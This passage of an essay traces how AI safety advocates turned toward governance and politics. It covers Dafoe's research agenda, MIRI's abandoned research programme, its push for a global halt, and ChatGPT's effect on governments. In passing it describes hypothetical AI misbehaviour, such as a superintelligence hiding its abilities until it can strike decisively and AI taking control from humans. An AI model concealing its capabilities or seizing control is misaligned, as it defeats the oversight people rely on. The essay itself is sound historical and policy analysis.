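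Bostrom and colleagues also point out that well-considered international norms, policies and institutions typically take years or decades to design and put in place. Yudkowsky had counted such delays against political strategies, but they can also be a reason to start sooner if takeoff is a long way off. The chapter's argument therefore depends on timelines and does not require a gradual takeoff.

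One of the chapter's suggestions would suit even a fast takeoff. The chapter says that if humanity might fail to coordinate against some catastrophic technology, it could be worth favouring a path on which one actor gains enough power to stabilise the world. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a single successful team, although here the actor could be a state.

### Why rivalry between states matters even if takeoff is fast

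Dafoe studied war before he turned to AI. At a 2017 conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, he said that most wars are small but a few enormous ones cause most battle deaths. He argued that someone who wants to save lives should therefore study wars like the Second World War, even though they are rare. He reasoned about AI in the same way. The AI researchers he and his colleagues had surveyed gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that machines would be better than people at every task within one or two decades, and their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome was 5 per cent. He thought those odds more than justified a large effort.

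His argument for working on politics rested on a conjecture that making an AI system safe may be fairly easy if the developer has time to test the final version, and almost impossible otherwise. If so, safety depends on whether developers have the time and the incentive to run the tests, and a race would take away both. He stressed that countries would be racing as well as companies.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that thorough tests take twelve months and that the AI will far surpass humans within a week of its release. A developer two years ahead of its nearest rival can finish the tests, but one only three months ahead has to skip most of them or risk coming second. If the rivals are in different countries, an agreement between the two governments could give the leader the missing nine months. The agreement would be useful even though the takeoff would still last only a week.

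This assumes that a developer can test the final system without triggering the takeoff. If self-improvement has a sudden threshold, as Yudkowsky thought, an AI might cross it during the tests. To avoid that, the developer would have to rely on tests of weaker systems, which might behave differently.

A fast takeoff could also give states more reason to get involved. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the first AI can take over the world, building it is "the ultimate arms race". Powerful militaries would be unlikely to leave that to a private company, and the writer expected the US military to confiscate any promising project eventually. Private developers might avoid this if takeoff surprised everybody, if they stayed hidden, or if they moved to a country where nobody could seize their work.

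The argument therefore holds only if governments recognize what they could gain from takeoff before it begins. In 2017 Dafoe doubted that many did. He thought a lot of people in government would dismiss superintelligence, and said official reports had treated it as too far off to consider.

Warning governments about advanced AI could backfire. The LessWrong post quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent advanced AI from being built because of its dangers. They thought it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Before publishing the post, its writer consulted two people privately, out of concern that publicity would make governments start racing sooner.

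Readers of the post disagreed about whether states could reach a deal. One side argued that two governments can bargain repeatedly, which is much easier than coordinating many private developers. The other argued that a secret AI project might be a few programmers in a few rooms, which would be much harder for inspectors to find than a nuclear weapons programme. That objection was stronger before leading AI models needed huge data centres.

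When an audience member asked Dafoe in 2017 whether humanity should just not build something with a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, he answered that stopping was politically infeasible. He expected governments to get more involved at some point, and wanted people to study how that might happen and try to influence it.

### A research agenda that left takeoff open

Dafoe's 2018 agenda takes no side on takeoff speed. New abilities might arrive gradually over decades, which would make it easier to anticipate and govern them, or they might come suddenly. He listed several ways this could happen, and one of them has a simple mathematical form. Suppose progress depends on three inputs, such as ideas, chips and data, and that it can go no further than the scarcest of them allows:

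progress = min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*)

If chips and data are both at 1 but ideas are at 0, progress is 0. A breakthrough that raises ideas to 1 immediately raises progress to 1 too, because the chips and data were already available. Researchers call an unused stock like this an *overhang*.

Dafoe put this question near the beginning because much of his agenda depended on the answer. If progress is sudden and covers many abilities at once, he wrote, much of the proposed research on the kinds of AI and the order in which they arrive "would be unproductive". He did not say the same about his questions on races between states, which would still matter because the racing would come before the jump.

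The scenario he used to motivate the field lies in between. In it, a leading laboratory realises a year from now that with a major effort it could probably develop superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in fields that might include hacking, persuasion and military strategy. It does not know which will come first or how to make the systems safe. As in Bostrom's moderate takeoff, governments would have to make do with existing institutions.

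Dafoe was more careful about races than many later advocates. He found it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, as with the developer who is only three months ahead, but he asked whether this was always true. He cited an economic model of a technology race in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart. If AI worked like that, a developer with a large lead would not necessarily be cautious.

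Dafoe also used the example of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. US intelligence already knew about Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade Americans that the satellite was not very significant. But public alarm changed US technology policy within months and led to the creation of the research agency now called DARPA. So governments can sometimes move very fast, but in this case fear pushed the United States into the kind of race Dafoe wanted to prevent with AI.

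### Three pictures of advanced AI

Two years later, Dafoe (2020) explained in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* how the case for governance work depends on the kind of AI people expect. He described three views and thought each had some value.

| View | What advanced AI is like | Example of a danger | Where to concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One or a few AI agents vastly more capable than people | An AI takes control from humans | The groups most likely to build it, and technical safety |
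| Ecology | Many varied AI systems, some of them more like services or companies than agents | Competition leaves people with no economic role | A wide range of institutions |
| General-purpose technology | Something like steam power or electricity, important even in mundane forms | Better sensors and weapons make nuclear war more likely | A wide range of institutions |

The ecology and technology views draw attention to what Dafoe calls structural risks. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, but it is hard to name a person or company whose better behaviour would have prevented them. If AI causes harm in this way, persuading the leading laboratories to be careful will not be enough, and existing institutions will matter much more.

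This makes it harder to claim that the field developed independently of beliefs about takeoff. Dafoe wrote that the superintelligence view is most useful for thinking about a fast takeoff. The ecology view roughly describes a gradual takeoff. His examples were Eric Drexler's forecast of many narrow but superhuman AI services, and a book by Hanson in which machines displace people economically without a superintelligence taking over at any single moment. By Dafoe's account, the broad case for working with governments and social scientists is stronger if AI develops gradually and in many places.

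The dependence is only partial. Better sensors and autonomous weapons could upset nuclear deterrence before any AI reached human level, which is a reason to worry regardless of one's view about takeoff. Dafoe also wanted a varied portfolio of work because he did not know which view was right. Someone who thought fast and gradual takeoff equally likely could have followed his advice.

These texts changed emphasis as belief in gradual takeoff spread. The 2016 chapter started from superintelligence and a plausible intelligence explosion. The 2018 agenda left the speed of takeoff open and cited Christiano's essay, then six months old, among the arguments against a sudden local jump. In 2020 Dafoe urged people concerned with the long-term future to also prepare for "more conventional scenarios". Christiano's essay cannot explain why the field started, but it may have influenced what the field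 later studied. The evidence for this is weak, since Dafoe wrote or co-wrote all three texts and may have adapted them to different readers.

Dafoe also answered the objection that early policy work will be obsolete by the time governments need it. He agreed that any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead was almost certain to fail. But he estimated that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the written results, such as the expertise, reputation and connections that researchers gained. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his warning helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for international control. When governments tried to negotiate it in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details that Wells could not have foreseen, including the beliefs of the individuals taking part. Dafoe wanted people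 who understood AI to have the trust of whoever took part next time. Such advisers could be useful in a crisis lasting a few weeks, when it would be too late to pass a law.

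## The case that short timelines and failing alignment research forced the turn

Dafoe and his colleagues studied politics alongside technical work. MIRI turned to politics because its leaders had come to believe that human-level AI was coming soon and that *alignment research*, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, was going too slowly to finish in time. They saw persuading governments to hold AI back as the remaining option. If most of the field reasoned this way, beliefs about takeoff speed had little to do with the governance turn.

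### A research programme that failed

MIRI's timelines shortened years before its strategy became political. According to the history on MIRI's website, in 2017 its leaders looked at the funding and progress of AI projects and became more concerned that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They responded with more technical research. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wanted new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on *gradient descent*, the method behind nearly all modern AI, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little. MIRI kept most of this work private.

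In December 2020 Soares wrote, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. But speed was part of the reason. Soares wrote that the field was working to a deadline, and that MIRI was moving too slowly given how far off its leaders thought AGI was. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI.)

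By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders already expected AI to arrive too soon for their research, but they did not turn to policy. They listed three possible plans, all for research: housing a wider range of approaches to alignment, committing to an entirely new approach, or carrying ideas from the old programme into a different one. MIRI wasn't short of money. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and skipped its winter fundraiser because its plans were unsettled.

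MIRI spent much of the next two years looking for a better plan and explaining its pessimism. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he didn't see how hard work alone could fix it. He could only suggest preparing for a miracle, some unknown development that would prove part of his picture of the world wrong.

On 1 April 2022 he announced, in a post that was only partly a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, then

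dignity = log<sub>2</sub>(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale, raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million is worth almost exactly one unit, as is raising it from 1 to about 2 per cent. People who adopt the scale have a reason to keep working on plans that will probably fail, as MIRI soon did.

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which argues that researchers must align the first dangerously powerful AI on the first attempt, because failure would kill everyone. He also argued that humanity couldn't simply decide not to build it, because chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. If the leading developers held back, weaker ones would build it a little later. He thought restraint would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He didn't expect anyone to bring that about, but nine months later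 he asked governments to do something close to it.

His views on takeoff had not softened. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he still expected AI to have fairly modest effects on the economy until shortly before it could destroy the world, which gave little reason to share Christiano's hopes about policy.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace, then the lead researcher at AI Impacts, reached a similar conclusion from outside MIRI in her December 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". She observed that people who feared a world-destroying machine had mostly tried to build a safe one first. They had rarely thought hard about preventing or delaying the dangerous one, an option she thought they had dismissed too quickly.

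She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. In the 1970s biologists themselves paused some experiments with recombinant DNA while they worked out safety rules. She also questioned the comparison between AI and an arms race. An ordinary arms race rewards the winner, but if the winner's AI would probably kill the winner too, each side has a selfish reason to slow down, provided it understands the danger.

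Grace's case requires less pessimism than MIRI's, because someone who thinks alignment research is going fairly well could still want a few more years for it. Her case also doesn't depend on a particular timeline or takeoff speed, though slowing AI is more urgent if it will arrive soon.

### The demand for a moratorium

In March 2023 TIME magazine published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which he considered far too little. He wrote that humanity was not ready and was not on track to become much readier in the foreseeable future.

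Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by states, with no exemption for governments or militaries. States would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms made each chip more useful. He argued that they should also be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI ranked above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

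His 2008 classification treated unanimous strategies as hopeless because a single defector could defeat them, and the threat of force was his answer to that problem. If the most powerful states agreed, they could impose the ban on everyone else, which turns a unanimous strategy into a majoritarian one. This strategy still needs competing states to agree, and enforcing the ban against a nuclear power might start a war. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the article on those grounds, and said it was time to take seriously the warnings against following a calculation of consequences wherever it leads.

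The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week. Harlan Stewart, of MIRI's communications team, recalled that it also led to some concerned questions at a White House press briefing.

### The reasons MIRI gave

Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive in October 2023. Three months later he published its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which set out three objectives adopted during 2023. The first was policy work to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. The second was communications, mainly to support the policy goal. The third was research, which would probably get a lower priority than the other two.

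Bourgon gave several reasons for the change:

1. Alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, seemed very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent extinction.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which made it more plausible that someone could build world-destroying AI with few or no new algorithmic ideas.
3. The public and policy-makers had responded better to arguments about extinction than MIRI had expected.
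4. Leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies had begun to warn about extinction in public.
5. Even if governments refused to act now, early policy work could give them something to build on if they became more alarmed later, for example after a major AI disaster that humanity survived.

The list does not include a changed view of takeoff speed. The fifth reason comes closest, because it allows for the kind of warning that Yudkowsky had not expected in 2013. But Bourgon mentioned a disaster only as a possibility and did not say that MIRI now expected a longer takeoff.

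MIRI's later documents suggest that belief in gradual takeoff didn't cause its turn. In a September briefing, MIRI (2024) argued that humanity would probably not survive a "wait and see" approach, because a superintelligent adversary would hide its full abilities until it could strike decisively. That contradicts the gradualist's hope that dangerous AI will reveal itself in stages. One commenter on *The Problem*, a later MIRI essay, complained that its case relied on very fast takeoff, and thought a three-year window with near-human AI would make it much harder to judge whether AI would take over. MIRI changed its strategy while critics were still arguing with it about takeoff speed, so its turn is a strong counterexample to the claim that belief in gradual takeoff moved the whole field.

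Shorter timelines are easier to document. Bourgon reported that in autumn 2023 MIRI had asked most of its researchers when they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years, or about 2032, and most predicted less than ten. One answer of 52 years helped raise the mean to 14.6. In 2013 Yudkowsky had imagined a date of about 2043. In a more recent account of its views, MIRI said it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

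Short timelines and failing research explain why MIRI wanted another plan, but not why it chose politics in 2023 instead of 2020. Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution, despite the lack of progress, because an international agreement would so obviously be difficult to get. Then its hope in technical work fell further, and its first attempts at reaching the public went better than expected. Both changes seem to have been necessary for the turn to politics. A member of MIRI's staff, replying to critics beneath the update, said that he would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if he thought anyone would solve alignment in time.

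MIRI's reasons also can't explain the earliest part of the governance turn. Open Philanthropy funded the launch of CSET almost two years before Soares announced that MIRI's research had failed. MIRI's total spending was between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Its influence came mostly from its ideas, which had shaped the way many people in AI safety first understood the problem.

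### Dissent inside and outside MIRI

Bourgon's update included a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research. She supported a short-term push on policy and communications, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. Regulators would need ways to measure whether an AI system was safe, and few people were developing them. She also thought persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. She wanted MIRI to supply the evidence for policy and leave more of the public campaigning to others.

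Some readers thought MIRI had given up on research too early. One estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to the alignment problem, many with similar intellectual backgrounds. If so, their failure would be weak evidence that the problem was intractable. The reader compared them to nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they had started from the wrong concepts.

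MIRI's failure is even weaker evidence about the methods other researchers use, because its 2017 programme tried to avoid gradient descent, while most alignment researchers study systems that companies build with it. Apart from that failure, Soares and Yudkowsky doubted other researchers' work because they thought most of it missed the central difficulties or assumed them away. Those doubts rest on their theory of what superhuman AI will be like, not on any failed experiment.

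Another reader said that MIRI's change of direction had discouraged young researchers who might have solved the problem. There was also a worry that if MIRI told everyone alignment was extremely hard, and companies then appeared to make progress on it, the public might stop listening to MIRI's other warnings, even if the progress was illusory.

### From strategy to campaign

In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*, which aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She wanted to reach policymakers, their staff and advisers, and the general public, whose opinions matter to elected politicians.

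Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and to stay within the *Overton window*, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed out of hand. She declined, writing that other organisations were already taking that approach and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. She feared that ordinary political bargaining would weaken any law until it was ineffective. In her view, legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

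MIRI chose not to invest in protests or in demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It supported other people's demonstrations of weaker abilities, but thought it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying ones.

Duleba also asked governments and AI companies to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers, technical controls and procedures they would need to stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to. Bourgon had described this smaller request as the best policy goal until a moratorium had enough support. It would let a government respond faster without requiring it to agree now that AI development should stop. But an off switch is useful only if leaders recognise the danger while they can still use it, and MIRI doubted that the AI itself would give them a clear warning. Leaders would have to be persuaded by argument or by earlier, lesser incidents.

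MIRI set up a technical governance team to work on these details. At first the team consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to expand it to between five and eight people by the end of 2024. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compares four possible futures:

| Scenario | What governments do |
|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the ability to restrict dangerous AI internationally, then use it |
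| US National Project | The United States races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere |
| Light-Touch | Governments intervene about as little as they do now |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow one another down through sabotage and deterrence |

According to the agenda, every scenario except the first carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Later in 2025 the team drafted an international agreement to postpone superintelligence until researchers worked out how to make it safe, which might take decades. By December, MIRI (2025) reported that its staff were spending more and more time with policy-makers in Washington, and Bourgon had testified to the Canadian House of Commons.

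Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to the general public in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built by any group with anything like current methods will have goals its makers did not choose and will kill everyone in pursuing them. Engineers "grow" modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, so nobody specifies its goals or can easily identify them afterwards. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and by December MIRI counted millions of views for Yudkowsky and Soares's interviews and appearances.

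Donors funded MIRI's new strategy, though in 2024 MIRI had been unsure they would. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. More than half of the fundraiser's about 350 donors were new, but returning donors supplied 62 per cent of the individual donations, so many existing supporters evidently accepted the change.

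MIRI has not softened its demands since. Its *Announcing* (2026), which introduced a news channel called AI StopWatch, described MIRI's work as informing policy-makers and the public about the need for a global halt. MIRI has also changed its mind about protests. *Open Thread 443*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes MIRI's plan for a march on Washington that will go ahead only if 100,000 people sign up. In late 2026 MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun, and pointed to calls from AI company leaders and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown.

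Some people outside MIRI now want to delay superintelligence until a specific date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 scenario in which AI leads to disaster, has called for postponing it to 2040. Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

### Whether short timelines favour politics

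Short timelines make delaying AI more necessary, but they also leave campaigners less time to secure a delay. If AI is nine years away, campaigners have nine years to get an agreement that Yudkowsky once thought would take decades of movement-building. Short timelines make political success less likely, so they are a reason to favour politics over research only if they reduce research's chances of success by more.

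An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose campaigners have a 3 per cent chance each year of winning a worldwide halt, because a crisis or a change of leadership could make one possible at any time. Their chance of winning it within *n* years is then

1 − 0.97<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose also that alignment research has to go through many steps one after another, so that it has an even chance of finishing within thirty years but almost no chance within nine.

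| | AI arrives in 30 years | AI arrives in 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Research finishes in time | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Governments agree to a halt in time | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The shorter timeline cuts the chance of a halt by more than half, but it cuts the chance of a research success far more. A halt goes from slightly more likely than a research success to 24 times as likely. Someone could therefore become much more pessimistic about politics and still be right to move into political work.

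The result depends on the assumption that political change can come suddenly but research success can't. Sputnik changed American technology policy within months, and the public response to AI in 2023 surprised even MIRI. But it is much easier for Congress to reorganise American research than for rival powers to agree to give up a technology they both want. The reader who compared alignment researchers to the physicists before Einstein also pointed out that scientific breakthroughs can arrive unexpectedly. If research also had a 3 per cent chance of succeeding each year, the two strategies would be equally likely to succeed on any timeline.

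A halt must also last long enough for the research to finish. In TIME, Yudkowsky suggested that solving the safety of superhuman AI could easily take thirty years. If AI would otherwise arrive in nine, the halt has to add at least 21 years and stay in force through several changes of government in every major power. He and Soares also doubt that people at today's level of intelligence should attempt the problem. They would prefer to enhance human intelligence first, which one reader of the 2024 update expected to take decades or generations. If the halt has an even chance of lasting long enough, and the research then has an even chance of succeeding, the 0.24 in the table falls to 0.06, which is still six times the chance of the research finishing without a halt.

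Bourgon's defence of the new strategy has the same structure. He wrote that MIRI's policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. A person who shares MIRI's timelines but gives current alignment methods a 30 per cent chance of working would stay in technical research. MIRI's argument therefore depends more on pessimism about alignment than on short timelines.

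People can support a pause without being quite that pessimistic. One critic, who had argued with MIRI since 2011, thought MIRI had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly and was now probably overconfident about how hard it was. The critic saw about a one in two chance of losing most of the future's value to an alignment failure, and considered that more than enough to justify a pause.

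## The case that ChatGPT opened the door

MIRI's leaders turned to politics partly because in 2023 they found officials and the public more willing to listen to them than they had expected, perhaps because millions of people, including the US president, had by then tried chatbots themselves. If so, that experience did more to bring governments into AI safety than any forecast about takeoff.

### From a chatbot to a summit

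OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had over a million users within five days (Time, 2023). The White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that October, but several of its advisers thought it was paying too little attention to AI. *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, Diamond's June 2023 report for CNN, says the surge of interest in ChatGPT made AI a central priority there. In early April, Biden watched an aide ask the chatbot to summarise a Supreme Court case about New Jersey and Delaware and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) dates the demonstration to March and says Biden's science adviser brought the laptop. In both accounts, the president's own staff showed him ChatGPT without the involvement of any AI safety group.

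Senior officials were soon meeting two or three times a week. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, told CNN that they had to "measure time in weeks". Zients had arrived in February with a background in the tech sector, and several people credited him with the faster pace, so ChatGPT may not have been the only cause.

AI safety groups did write the two best-known public statements of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused.

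One of the signatories was Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. At the start of May, Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Neither Bengio nor Hinton came from an AI safety organisation. Hinton's case also fits the ChatGPT explanation badly, because a senior researcher at Google could already see what language models could do. His change of forecast explains his decision better.

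On 30 May both men signed a one-sentence statement, written by the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) also names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, and Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 in all. The statement made it more acceptable for officials to take extinction seriously, but the political response had already begun. Earlier that month Biden had dropped in on a White House meeting of AI chief executives and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger".

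Other governments moved at about the same time. According to the legal publication Lawfare, AI was not central to the G7 summits of 2021 or 2022. After ChatGPT's release, Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers. The code's recommendations include testing for the risk of "self-replicating" models, the kind of danger AI safety researchers had been describing for years.

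Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. Senators chose the subjects and the guests, most of whom came from companies, universities, unions and civil society groups. Malo Bourgon of MIRI was a guest at one of the last forums, which covered "doomsday scenarios". In this case, AI safety groups were responding to demand from senators.

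Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. Fortune (2023) reports that it gave agencies between 90 and 365 days to carry out its tasks, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security. Fortune adds that Biden's final review was planned for half an hour but took 70 minutes, in a week that included a mass shooting and a war. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) describes the former president's part in the drafting. Reporters notice presidents more than staff work, but the order's reporting threshold for large training runs relied on a measure that AI governance researchers had been studying.

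The British summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 and 2 November. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it, and Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur on loan to the government, organised it. Representatives of 28 governments, including China's, signed a declaration. Chace points out in *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety deserves two and a half cheers* that the text avoids the word "existential" but comes very close to it. At the time of the summit, Britain turned a taskforce it had set up that spring into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The United States announced an institute of its own. Its head of AI safety, hired in April 2024, was Paul Christiano, who had hoped in 2018 that a gradual takeoff would give policy-makers time to respond.

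AI safety advocates' strongest claim to credit is in Britain. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht attributes both the summit and the institute to Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent advocates. He thinks these meetings worked because politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI and badly wanted someone to explain it. The people who could explain it could also tell them what to worry about. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET in 2019 to meet this kind of demand.

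Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, gives advocates less credit. He wrote just after the executive order that the timing strongly suggested governments were reacting to language models, not to any special push by effective altruists. He and Leicht can both be right, since governments acted in 2023 because of ChatGPT and talked about extinction partly because of the advocates. In June the White House was working on misinformation, cybersecurity, jobs and equity, and its agenda might have stayed limited to those issues without the advocates.

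### Whether access mattered more than ability

If officials pay attention to AI because they use it, they should have paid almost no attention to a model of similar ability that was harder to access. GPT-3 roughly fits this prediction. In June 2020, OpenAI released it to approved developers through an API, a connection that lets one program send text to another. It impressed programmers but drew little attention from politicians. ChatGPT, by contrast, was a free web page where anyone could type a question.

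That comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's models also improved a great deal between 2020 and 2022. MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) offers a better one. In it, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year before ChatGPT came out. His colleague John Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ much from those of the earlier models, but that it was more accessible and easier to use. OpenAI had added some conversational data to the training and slightly adjusted the process. It had not expected a sensation, and its staff had tried not to oversell the result.

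So for most of 2022 the ability existed without the political attention. Famous people had also warned about AI well before then. *The Overton Window widens*, a post written to reassure people who felt too embarrassed to raise the subject, mentions Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Hawking, who died in 2018, may have raised public awareness, but his warnings had not led to a summit.

But a free chatbot isn't enough either. In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3 on the web to anyone in the United States, but it was not very good, and no president asked to see it. Access and ability seem to multiply rather than add, so a low value for either leaves very little effect. GPT-4 then raised ability again in March 2023, just before the pause letter and at about the time of Biden's demonstration, so even the political events of that spring can't be attributed to access alone.

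ChatGPT's effect on voters is also harder to see than its effect on officials. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked in the White House science office until 2022, told CNN that ChatGPT served to "democratize the fear" that specialists already had. But the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of American adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose by seven points every year, from 26 per cent in 2022 to 47 per cent in 2025, with no larger jump in 2023. Though these figures measure awareness of AI rather than fear of it, they suggest that ChatGPT mostly helped AI safety reach officials rather than voters.

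### Whether visibility is separate from gradual progress

Believers in a gradual takeoff can reasonably reply that they expected this. Christiano had expected people to build and use weaker AI before stronger AI, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord had thought that a slow takeoff could cause widespread public concern. On this reading, ChatGPT is an ordinary example of the weaker system that people notice first, so governments that reacted to it were reacting to gradual progress.

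Barnett makes the argument at length. He thinks many stories about AI risk depend on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", that society will hardly react until it is too late. In one such story, by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets within days, as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert objected in the comments that people would react much more strongly than to an oil spill, which they understand, because this harm would come from a strange technology that was growing more powerful every year. Barnett thought the events of 2023 had proved Schubert right, because governments had reacted even though AI had done little harm and had barely affected the economy.

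He traced the assumption to the idea of a fast takeoff inside one project, which Yudkowsky had called "a brain in a box in a basement" in his 2011 debate with Hanson. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for AGI, meaning no event after which everyone would know that it was time to act and that nobody would look foolish for doing so. The basement prediction has fared badly, since AI companies have millions of customers and buildings full of chips. The fire alarm argument has held up better, because plenty of informed people still dispute that human-level AI is close, though ChatGPT made the subject much less embarrassing to talk about.

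Gradualists claim to have predicted the events of 2023, but those events came before takeoff. Although they show that people notice AI as it approaches human level, a world with useful chatbots in 2022 could still have a takeoff that lasts two weeks.

AI progress was about as gradual in 2021 as in 2023, but governments mostly ignored it until OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web. Google had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public. If OpenAI had been equally cautious, the first language model that most ministers tried might have been considerably stronger. *Risk Awareness Moments* is a forum post about the points at which a group of people comes to take AI risk seriously. It treats these moments as partly a matter of choice, because people can bring them forward by raising the alarm, while the nature of AI progress only makes them more or less likely.

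A gradualist can answer that some company was bound to release a good chatbot soon, since there was so much money in it. That is probably true, give or take a year or two, but in a three-year takeoff that is a large part of the time governments have. Gradual progress therefore makes it possible for people to see AI advancing, but whether they see it early enough to be useful depends on what companies decide.

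Neither reading fits the period after 2023 well. Barnett had expected rules to become stricter as AI improved. He put the probability that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035 at 60 to 90 per cent, and he advised advocates to worry more about the quality of regulation than about whether it would happen. Models then got better and more people used them, but political interest in safety fell. Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office, and weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

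Leicht's explanation is that first impressions happen only once. Politicians soon learned more about AI and overestimated how much they knew, so they stopped looking for neutral experts. They also came to associate AI safety with the Democrats. Some people in the field had half expected this. The opening post of *Widening Overton Window*, a spring 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares the moment to the early days of covid, when people could still talk about the subject honestly before it became partisan, and suggests that the chance might not last. Familiarity with AI apparently makes governments interested in it, but doesn't reliably keep them interested in its dangers.

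### When the public can't use the strongest models

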